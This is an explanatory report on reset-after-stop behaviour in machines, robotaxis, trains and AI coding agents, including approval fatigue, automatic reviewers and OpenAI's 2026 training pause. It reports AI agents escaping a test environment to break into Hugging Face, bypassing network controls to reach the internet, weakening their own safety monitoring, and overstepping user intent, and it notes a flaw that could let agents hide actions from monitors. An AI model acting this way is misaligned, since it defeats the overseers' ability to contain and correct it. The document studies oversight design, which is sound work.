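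An electrician can wire a physical reset button so that it works only when someone presses it by hand. Neither the truck's navigation software nor an intruder on the company's network can then trigger the reset. A remote reset has to pass through software, so a programming error or a stolen password could release a hundred trucks without anyone looking at them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its software agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is another reason to prevent software from operating the reset.

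### The danger of walking up to a stopped machine

In December 2015, a driverless forklift at a bottling plant in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm. Its sensors had probably detected a strip of plastic wrap hanging from the forks. A dock coordinator apparently bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull the strip away, without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the strip was gone, the forklift resumed by itself, and the forks came down and crushed him.

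The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). The truck would then have stayed still until someone reset it. Other employees said plastic strips often set off the alarms, so clearing the strips was probably routine.

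The accident shows both the danger of sending people to a machine that can restart by itself and the value of a latched stop. If the obstacle stop had latched, the forks would have stayed up while he worked. Even with a remote reset, someone would have had to go to the machine to remove the plastic. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the plant later bought long-handled tools so that workers could do this from further away.

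Accident statistics suggest that clearing faults is one of the more dangerous jobs around robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) lists 41 deaths, 24 of them during maintenance. The records described the task in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of those 17 the victim was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Those 12 make up 29% of all the deaths, and the true share is probably higher because many of the older records gave few details.

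*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%, and 46% happened while the robot was operating, typically during irregular tasks such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

Most of the robots in Layne's study were fixed in place, but mobile robots caused 23 of the 77 accidents that *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified in US reports of severe injuries. Those 23 accidents mainly broke people's legs and feet.

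These studies do not give the risk per visit, because nobody counted the times people cleared a fault safely. They also do not separate the risk of pressing reset from the risk of the work before it. A person who presses a button outside the danger zone runs far less risk than one who reaches into the machine to free a jam. The figures are therefore a strong argument for cutting the power before anyone reaches in, but a weaker one for moving the reset button to an office.

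### How remote recovery works

On a large site, it can take a person several minutes to reach a stopped machine. Walking along the aisles between opposite corners of a square 500,000-square-foot warehouse takes about five minutes. On public roads the delay can be much longer. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

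#### Warehouse robots

Plus One Robotics sells robots that sort parcels and unload pallets. When a robot cannot handle a parcel, a remote worker can examine the problem and send an instruction that lets the robot continue. The company's *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives its own figures for 60 robots at five customers, which needed 3.8 million remote interventions in 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. Workers respond in 2 to 5 seconds, the robot stops for 5 to 10 seconds, and remote workers can correct more than 98% of the problems.

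If those picks took place over one year, each robot needed help about 170 times a day. One worker could then cover 50 to 100 robots, assuming requests arrived evenly and each took the worker as long as it took the robot. In practice, requests come in bursts, so a company would need spare staff.

A remote worker can check how to pick up a parcel in 2 to 5 seconds because the question is narrow, the image usually contains the answer, and a mistake may only mean a dropped box. Most safety stops need a longer check. In five seconds, about the time the driver at Chalfont & Latimer took to reset his train, a remote worker could see a person standing in the middle of the picture, but could not search the rest of the area or find out why the machine had stopped. The vendor's figures measure how quickly and how often workers restarted robots, but not how often they should have left one stopped.

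Putting safety stops in the same queue as parcel requests could be dangerous. Sixty robots, each sending 170 requests a day, together produce about seven a minute. A worker used to answering those within seconds might answer a safety stop just as fast.

The low cost of remote interventions could also make a company less interested in fixing false stops. The vendor estimates that 300,000 interventions cost about $15 million with local staff ($50 each) and $750,000 with remote staff ($2.50 each). At those rates, the example warehouse would pay $50,000 a month to clear its 1,000 stops in person and $2,500 to clear them remotely. A manager paying $50,000 a month has a good reason to move the badly placed racks. The real difference may be smaller, because the vendor also reports that its 3.8 million interventions saved customers nearly $5 million, or about $1.30 per intervention.

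Remote staff can sometimes find the cause of a fault, too. Plus One gives the example of a worn suction cup, which makes a robot fail at one pick after another. An experienced operator may recognise the pattern remotely, but someone on site still has to change the cup.

#### Driverless mine trucks

Mines can be even harder to reach. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Controllers follow the trucks on a digital map and can send them instructions. If a truck has a mechanical fault, or stops for an object the controllers cannot identify, someone at the mine has to drive out to it.

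A person sent to check an object on a mine road enters the path of other driverless trucks, each weighing hundreds of tonnes when loaded, so the mine must first keep those trucks away. If a camera clearly shows a rock, sending someone may add more risk than it removes. In thick dust, however, the camera may not show whether the object is a rock or a vehicle. Mining companies publish few figures on how long controllers take to decide whether to restart a truck, so it is hard to judge how carefully controllers look.

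#### Robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents do not watch the cars continuously. When the driving software has low confidence about something, it sends an agent a specific question, and it can use or reject the answer.

Waymo puts the typical one-way delay in the connection at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. This excludes the time the agent needs to look at the scene and decide, for which Waymo gives no figure.

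The number of decisions each agent makes is also unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies developing driverless vehicles, found that none would disclose how often remote staff intervened. Without that figure, the ratio of one agent to 43 cars doesn't show how busy each agent is.

### When remote staff fall behind

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for an agent to confirm it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and that agents took longer than usual to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

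Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the delay caused by remote staff.

A queue like this can grow quickly. If all 829 cars were on the road at once and each request took an agent 30 seconds, one request per car every ten minutes would require 41 agents. One every five minutes would require 83, more than the roughly 70 Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, and the queue would grow as long as that rate continued.

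The stationary cars also put other people at risk. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one emergency worker was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they deal with each car separately.

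As part of its remedy, Waymo now tells its cars which areas have lost power so that they can cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Reducing the checks is sensible if agents almost always answered yes and were right to do so. Waymo does not report how often they answered no, so readers cannot tell what the checks had been preventing.

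### When remote staff give the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms extended while it picked up students. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered no. The car then drove past the bus. No crash occurred, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

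As on the Smiler, the machine had stopped correctly and a person released it. The software could have rejected the answer but did not. All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites this case as a reason to doubt those assurances.

Whether distance caused the mistake is less clear. Five human drivers on the same street also passed the bus, although they could see it directly. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, but the Waymo agents without one work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. To do so, they would need to know what the agent could see on the screen, how long they looked, and whether the other cars driving past made "no" seem more plausible.

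Tesla allows remote staff to drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour, which requires a much better view than answering a question does. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because a car would not move forward. According to Electrek (2026), the remote operator took over, turned left and drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports five crashes of this kind, two of them at about 1 mile per hour or less. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

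In another case, remote staff handled a more serious stop with more care. After a Waymo hit a child, who got up and walked to the kerb, an agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries and, unlike the woman under the Cruise taxi, was clear of the car before it moved again.

### Which stops need someone there?

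In the example warehouse, workers who spend 40 hours a month inspecting trucks in person prevent about 4.3 dangerous restarts. A remote worker who instead watched the video from every stop for one minute would need about 17 hours. If the video reveals 60% of the ten problems that the automatic checks missed, the remote worker prevents 6 dangerous restarts. Remote inspection prevents more dangerous restarts than visits as long as the video reveals more than 43% of those problems.

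The remote worker's advantage depends on having good information and watching for the full minute. With only the truck's ordinary status screen, the remote worker would prevent just one. The warehouse could also use the 23 hours it saved to visit about 280 trucks where the video left some doubt.

The right choice therefore depends mainly on whether the missing information can reach a screen.

| Stop | Does someone need to go? | What a remote worker would need |
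|---|---|---|
| An obstacle in the path that has since moved | Usually not | Live video of the whole path and a recording of what caused the stop |
| The software cannot interpret a scene, such as a dark traffic light | Usually not | A clear view, enough time, and few enough requests to keep up |
| A safeguard that people can pass and then stand behind | Yes, unless cameras or sensors cover the whole space | A view with no hidden areas |
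| Possible contact with a person | Yes, unless video clearly shows that everyone is clear | Views under and around the vehicle, and a recording of the impact |
| An emergency stop | Yes, someone has to release the device | An explanation from the person who pressed it can help, but does not replace the visit |
| A damaged sensor or an internal fault | Yes, if the repair or inspection is physical | Fault data can help a technician prepare |
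| Repeated stops with no known cause | Yes | The history of earlier stops, to show where to look |

Remote staff also need someone nearby to send to the machine. At a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to drive a Waymo out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). If a stopped machine is blocking a road and the nearest technician is an hour away, a remote worker will feel strong pressure to release the machine even if they are unsure what the video shows.

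## Do people who approve the actions of AI agents fall into the same habit?

A programmer asks an AI agent to clean up an old project. The agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Before certain steps, the program that runs these tools pauses, shows her the command and waits for her to click "approve". She may see dozens of these prompts in a day, almost all for harmless steps.

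### How a prompt compares with a reset

When an AI agent needs approval, work stops until a person releases it, and the release is nearly always harmless, just as with a reset. The programmer using the agent also wants the work to continue, as do the people waiting for a stopped truck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the user's double role among the difficulties of overseeing agents, since she is pursuing her own goal while she is supposed to check every step towards it.

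An approval prompt comes before the risky step, so refusing it prevents the harm. The Therac-25 in Tyler, by contrast, paused only after the first burst of radiation had reached the patient. Refusing also delays the work little, because the agent can usually look for another way to do the job.

A safety stop normally means that a sensor or control circuit has detected something. Many approval prompts for AI agents appear only because a command is of a certain type, so a programmer may get the same prompt for deleting a temporary file as for deleting a year's work. Even when such a system works perfectly, it produces long runs of prompts for harmless commands, which is how people learn to dismiss alarms.

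In replies to a US government consultation in 2026, the AI developers Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to confirm each action. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic has found that experienced users let agents run without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Some of these users may be overseeing agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action.

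### How often do people say no?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Neither figure proves that users approve by habit. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will approve about 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they think about some requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

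Many users have turned off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

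Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. In the formula for human resets, this share is an estimate of q × d, the chance that a person looks and that looking reveals the problem. The share is not far above the 9% for the invented warehouse worker who looks one time in ten.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. Fatigue within the session cannot explain why testers missed about 83% early on. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about files that were not theirs. Asking them afterwards why they approved the command would have helped separate these explanations.

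The testers could have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, or less careful because they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check.

### Prompts that hide the danger

Real commands can be harder to judge than the planted one, which the testers could have recognised by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. They include 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

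The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. They found that human review contributed to 105 cases, or 36%. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give them enough information. A few cases involved both problems.

In the 80 cases, users had switched off the prompts, possibly because of approval fatigue, so the accidents did not come from reading a prompt carelessly. Zhong and colleagues say users made this choice because they could otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

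The 31 uninformative prompts are closer to the truck's status screen, which an operator can read carefully without learning that the scanner is crooked. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a script called "setup.py". The name is routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

The model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases and the software around it to 218, so the user was seldom the only factor. Like accident reports, these cases leave out refusals and harmless approvals, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk per approval.

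### What users say they do

For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 18 software practitioners described in interviews how they handle permission requests. The researchers then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their behaviour:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
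- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

These answers probably make users look more careful than they are, since few people like to call themselves careless. The researchers also recruited some participants through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to programmers in general.

Still, the answers suggest that many users pay more attention to some requests than to others. Of the users, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The nurses in Philadelphia were similarly selective about alarms.

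Rationing works only if users can recognise the important requests. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent did something other than what they expected. In the survey, 62.6% said they sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. A nurse who is unsure about a monitor can look at the child, but a programmer may have no quick way to see what a command would change.

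### Can more questions make a system less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of a reviewer whose attention runs down. No people took part. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets worse:

Chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, this reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

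An automatic guard scores 125 possible agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If it sends all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions get through, because the reviewer is tired for most of them. Sending only the riskiest 64% lowers that figure to 42%. Sending fewer would tire the reviewer less, but the guard would let too many dangerous actions through unreviewed. At a capacity of 50, the best share to send rises to 72%.

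Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue. Exactly where the pattern appears also depends on the 125 test actions, most of them deliberately difficult, which Turan alone labelled as safe or dangerous. The model shows that extra questions can do harm under plausible conditions, but a company cannot use it to decide how many questions to ask.

Its most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real users start that low, asking them fewer questions can raise safety only a little by preserving their attention. They would also need better information, or some other check would have to catch most of the dangerous commands.

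### Ways to ask less and show more

A developer can start by removing approval requests for steps that cannot do lasting harm. In its automatic mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without asking. The user can inspect the edits later and reverse them with version control, software that stores earlier versions of files.

#### Automatic screening

A second AI model reviews most other actions in this mode, including commands. A quick first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass re-examines what the first one blocked. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

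This reviewer does not tire, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work is not permission to overwrite its history.

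#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. It needs no attention from the user while it works, and it limits the damage from a bad approval. But an agent can still delete the project files inside the sandbox, and a tight sandbox can block legitimate work. When the sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to run it outside, which creates another prompt. Zhong and colleagues report that these repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

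#### Effects instead of commands

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it has added, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. The agent cannot make that decision itself. The user therefore answers fewer questions and judges actual results instead of predicting them from a line of code.

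In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, but they remained provisional, so a user could still reject them. A user who accepts the final list without reading it would lose that protection. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system (99%) and needed the user less.

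A final review comes too late for actions that cannot be undone, such as reading a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent accesses sensitive files. YoloFS also covers only files, and a provisional copy would not reverse a sent email or a payment.

#### Separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to notice their own fatigue. They also ask developers to add deliberate friction at important moments. The paper does not test these proposals. If developers added friction at every step, people would probably click through it as automatically as operators press a second confirmation button on a machine.

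An automatic reviewer separates the roles in another way, because it has no deadline to meet. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from it, so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the decision. Withholding them could also help a human reviewer if the agent's confident summary makes her less inclined to check.

### Do fewer questions mean fewer chances to catch an error?

Removing a prompt removes someone's chance to say no. In this respect a prompt is more like a safety stop than a control-room alarm, because without it the action goes ahead. This objection to removing prompts is strongest for people who do read each request. Anthropic wrote that its automatic mode was arguably a step backwards for them, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

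The experiment with planted commands gives a fairly direct answer for the average user. Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 commands it had shown to the testers, and the published totals allow a full comparison between the check and the testers.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
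| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automatic check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Having a person answer every prompt as well would have raised this to 89.6%. A person adds most where the automatic check fails, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

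Evidence from real sessions suggests the same, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

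Asking people to approve fewer actions is not enough unless another effective check replaces their approval. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules stopped the least overreach. People who wrote them set most of the rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

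An automatic reviewer that wrongly accepts a certain command may also accept it for every user, a risk that a crowd of inattentive users does not pose. A company that removes prompts therefore needs to keep testing the reviewer with planted commands, and still have a person decide on actions that nobody can undo.

### How OpenAI restarted after its September pause

People give an approval prompt a few seconds of attention, but an AI company that halts its own training can spend days considering the restart, because such halts are rare and a mistake could be serious. OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is a well-documented example.

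In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. The rule requires staff to stop the activity when they are unsure, whereas an operator at a reset button can restart a machine without resolving the doubt.

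#### The alert and the delay

On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls that should have kept it off the live internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

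Acknowledging the alert had not stopped the agent. If the August rule applied to this alert, the delay was five times the limit. The failure was the opposite of a hasty reset, because people hesitated to stop an agent that was still running.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It decided to restart only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own defences to look for others.

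#### What changed before work resumed

OpenAI added controls at two independent layers to block the route the agent had used. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, some of which let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October.

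The second condition mattered a great deal. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few limited connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that its test agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. If the company had closed only the original gap, it would have restarted with other ways out still open. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, although the training had already been penalising that behaviour correctly.

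This was far more than a habitual reset, but OpenAI set the conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. Outside evidence is limited. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

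In November, OpenAI described further conditions for its research. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.

A central system called Control Room checks that each job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to stop, and that it refuses all requests if it breaks down. A monitoring system can send the instruction without waiting for staff, but if a person must decide and is unsure what an alert means, the job keeps running until that person decides.

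## How can a reset requirement be made to work?

OpenAI took eleven days over one restart, but a warehouse with 1,000 stops a month has to release most of its trucks within minutes. The warehouse can expect careful resets only if it first reduces the number of stops. It also needs protection for when a worker presses the button without looking.

### Removing false stops at the source

Suppose again that 20 of the warehouse's 1,000 monthly stops are genuine. Engineers then move badly placed racks and clean the scanners. This removes 800 false stops, so 20 of the remaining 200 stops are genuine.

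| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a month | 1,000 | 200 |
| Genuine stops | 20 | 20 |
| Genuine share | 2% | 10% |
| Time to inspect every stop | 83 hours | 17 hours |
| Inspections for each dangerous restart prevented | 111 | 22 |

With 40 hours a month for inspections, workers can now check every stop and prevent 9 dangerous restarts, instead of about 4.

They may still not do so. If they matched their inspection rate to the share of stops that are genuine, as most of Bliss's students did with alarms, they would now inspect 10% of stops instead of 2% and prevent only 0.9 dangerous restarts a month. Reducing false stops makes inspections practical, but the company still has to insist on them.

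Alarm rationalisation shows how to find the few sources that cause most stops. One British rail operator found some of its sources when it began checking train records daily for automatic braking. The checks revealed places where the track equipment was badly positioned or set, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group.

A careless fix can also remove genuine stops. If the engineers made the scanners slower to react and this removed 2 of the 20 genuine stops, about 9% of stops would still be genuine, and the monthly figures would look almost as good. But in those two cases the truck would no longer brake, and nobody would be called to inspect it.

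Extra protection can make operators more likely to reset and continue. The Train Protection Strategy Group considered making the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) intervene at lower speeds on trains with weaker brakes. This would have shortened some overruns past red signals, but it would also have stopped more trains. The group feared that drivers would then lose faith in the system and reset and continue more often, and it rejected the change partly for that reason.

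### Sorting the stops that remain

A company can save its workers' attention by deciding in advance who may clear each kind of stop.

| Who clears it | Suitable stops |
|---|---|
| The machine itself | An obstacle has left an area that the sensors cover completely |
| An operator | The cause is one she can see and correct, such as loose pallet wrap |
| A specialist | An internal fault, possible contact with a person, a repeated stop, or a stop with no known cause |

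RAIB's *Report 04/2021 Chalfont & Latimer* (2021) explains that British train drivers need not call the signaller immediately after the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stops their train if it was approaching the buffers at the end of a track.

Sorting stops into categories fails when a dangerous stop is put in a category that is easy to reset, as overdoses were on the Therac-25. It also fails when the operator chooses the category, because someone who has misdiagnosed a stop, like the Chiltern driver at Chalfont & Latimer, will choose the wrong one.

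The controller should use recorded data to decide which stops the operator can reset, and send any it cannot classify to a specialist. This requires enough specialists to respond quickly. If trucks wait half a day for one, managers will soon ask to let operators reset more of the stops themselves.

### Messages that name the cause

TPWS shares its reset button with the older Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a horn before caution and red signals. If the driver does not press the button within two or three seconds, AWS applies the brakes. On the older cab panel, the same light flashes whether the driver has passed a red signal, approached one too fast or pressed the button too late. No alarm sounds when a driver passes a red signal. A driver can therefore run past a red signal and believe he was only slow to press the button.

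When one train company first tried TPWS stops in a driving simulator, drivers often failed to realise that TPWS had applied the brakes, or they shut down the driving desk and restarted it, which resets the system. When the signaller asked whether they had isolated TPWS, many replied that they would do it now. The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes these errors more to difficulty recognising when the rules apply than to ignorance of them.

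#### The three-light panel

RSSB's research project *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)* aimed to help drivers work out why the brakes had come on. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers tested several new panels alongside the existing one. On human-factors grounds, they preferred a design with three indicator lights, which distinguishes causes that the old panel shows in the same way. A recorded voice also warns the driver when the train has passed a red signal or gone too fast.

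The new panel also prevents drivers from releasing the brakes by switching the desk off and on, which is roughly what the freight driver at Purley did with his key. A spoken warning would have conflicted with the green signal he thought applied to him, and might have prompted him to call the signaller.

Industry standards require the three-light panel on new trains. Its benefit in service is hard to judge, because the published count of 41 reset-and-continue events does not separate trains with old panels from trains with new ones.

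#### Why companies did not refit older trains

A working group led by the train operators' association found that the new panel added very little to the cost of a new train, but judged that refitting existing trains was not "reasonably practicable". This British legal test compares the cost of a measure with the risk it would remove. Each company then made its own decision.

The Train Protection Strategy Group estimated the remaining risk from collisions and derailments that TPWS could influence at 0.66 deaths a year, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. At £1.8 million for each death prevented, plus a similar sum for damage in each accident, the test justified spending only about £2.4 million a year to remove that risk completely. New panels would remove only part of the risk, so they justified spending less, and that money had to cover the national fleet.

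However, these figures come from the risk model that treated "reset and continue" as largely solved, so they leave out much of the problem the panel was designed to address. The group later updated the analysis so that companies could reconsider. Because a train can run for 35 years, changing only new trains leaves old panels in use for decades.

### A forced delay

After a TPWS stop, the equipment holds the brakes on for 60 seconds, so the driver gains nothing by pressing reset at once and has a minute to look at the panel and call the signaller.

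The driver can also do nothing during that minute. If he presses reset early, the brakes release automatically and the warning light goes out when the minute ends, so a driver who has not yet noticed the light may never see it. The 41 drivers who carried on after passing red signals all had trains with TPWS. Some may have waited out the minute, while others, like the driver at Purley, bypassed it.

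The tripcock at Chalfont & Latimer did not make the driver wait before resetting it. A minute's wait might have made him reconsider, but he needed new information more than time.

A delay is therefore more useful if the operator has something to examine while she waits, such as a recording of what the scanner detected. The warehouse also loses less truck time to delays when stops are rare. With a one-minute delay after every stop, it would lose about 17 hours of truck time a month at 1,000 stops, and about 3 hours at 200.

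### A limit on repeated resets

*Just Reset It* (2023), a safety bulletin from the US energy trade association American Clean Power, describes a solar site where circuit breakers kept tripping in summer. The site earned a high price for its electricity, and managers had told the technician to restore power immediately. He sometimes reset a breaker several times a day. The staff blamed the inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid and had known faults.

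A new site manager let technicians reset a tripped breaker once. If it tripped again that day, they had to leave it off. An engineering review then found that the breaker's design and rating made it trip in hot weather. After the site fixed the breakers, the inverters failed less often too, because the repeated hard shutdowns had been damaging them.

The bulletin describes only one site and gives no figures, but it shows how a limit on resets can lead to a diagnosis. While the technician kept resetting the equipment, the fault took a few minutes of his time. Managers had a reason to pay for an investigation once the equipment had to stay off and the company lost a day's sales.

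The number of permitted resets should suit the danger, as the contrast between oil burners and the Therac-25 showed. The period over which resets are counted is just as important. Under a limit of one reset a day, a fault that returns every morning could go uninvestigated for years. AirAsia's narrow definition of a repetitive defect had a similar effect on the handling of rudder limiter faults. A better counter would count each fault code over months and combine the counts from similar machines.

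### A second person's authority

A second person helps most if they know something the first does not, as a signaller does. A second person looking at the same screen adds less. If each notices 10% of the problems independently, together they notice 19%. If the second person signs because the first has signed, the pair still notices only 10%, and the first may take less care because someone else is going to check.

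Calling the second person must also become a habit. Chiltern Railways' instructions told drivers to contact the signaller after a tripcock stop on Underground track, but did not say they had to do so immediately. The company's written test on those lines had no question about it. According to RAIB, a risk assessment of the route had identified that a train could reach the junction after an unauthorised reset, and had relied on training to prevent this.

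In *RAIB Report*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator, Stewart (2022) lists what Chiltern did after the incident. It put warning labels about tripcock resets in its cabs, rewrote the instructions with the critical rules in red, and agreed a procedure for false tripcock stops on national lines. It also began assessing all its drivers to a stricter standard. These measures cost little and remove the ambiguity in the old rules, but they still depend on the driver to remember the rule and make the call.

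### Reduced speed after a reset

London Underground's Metropolitan line trains have a safeguard that works even if the driver has misunderstood the stop. Speed Control After Tripping (SCAT) holds a train to 10 miles per hour for three minutes after a tripcock reset.

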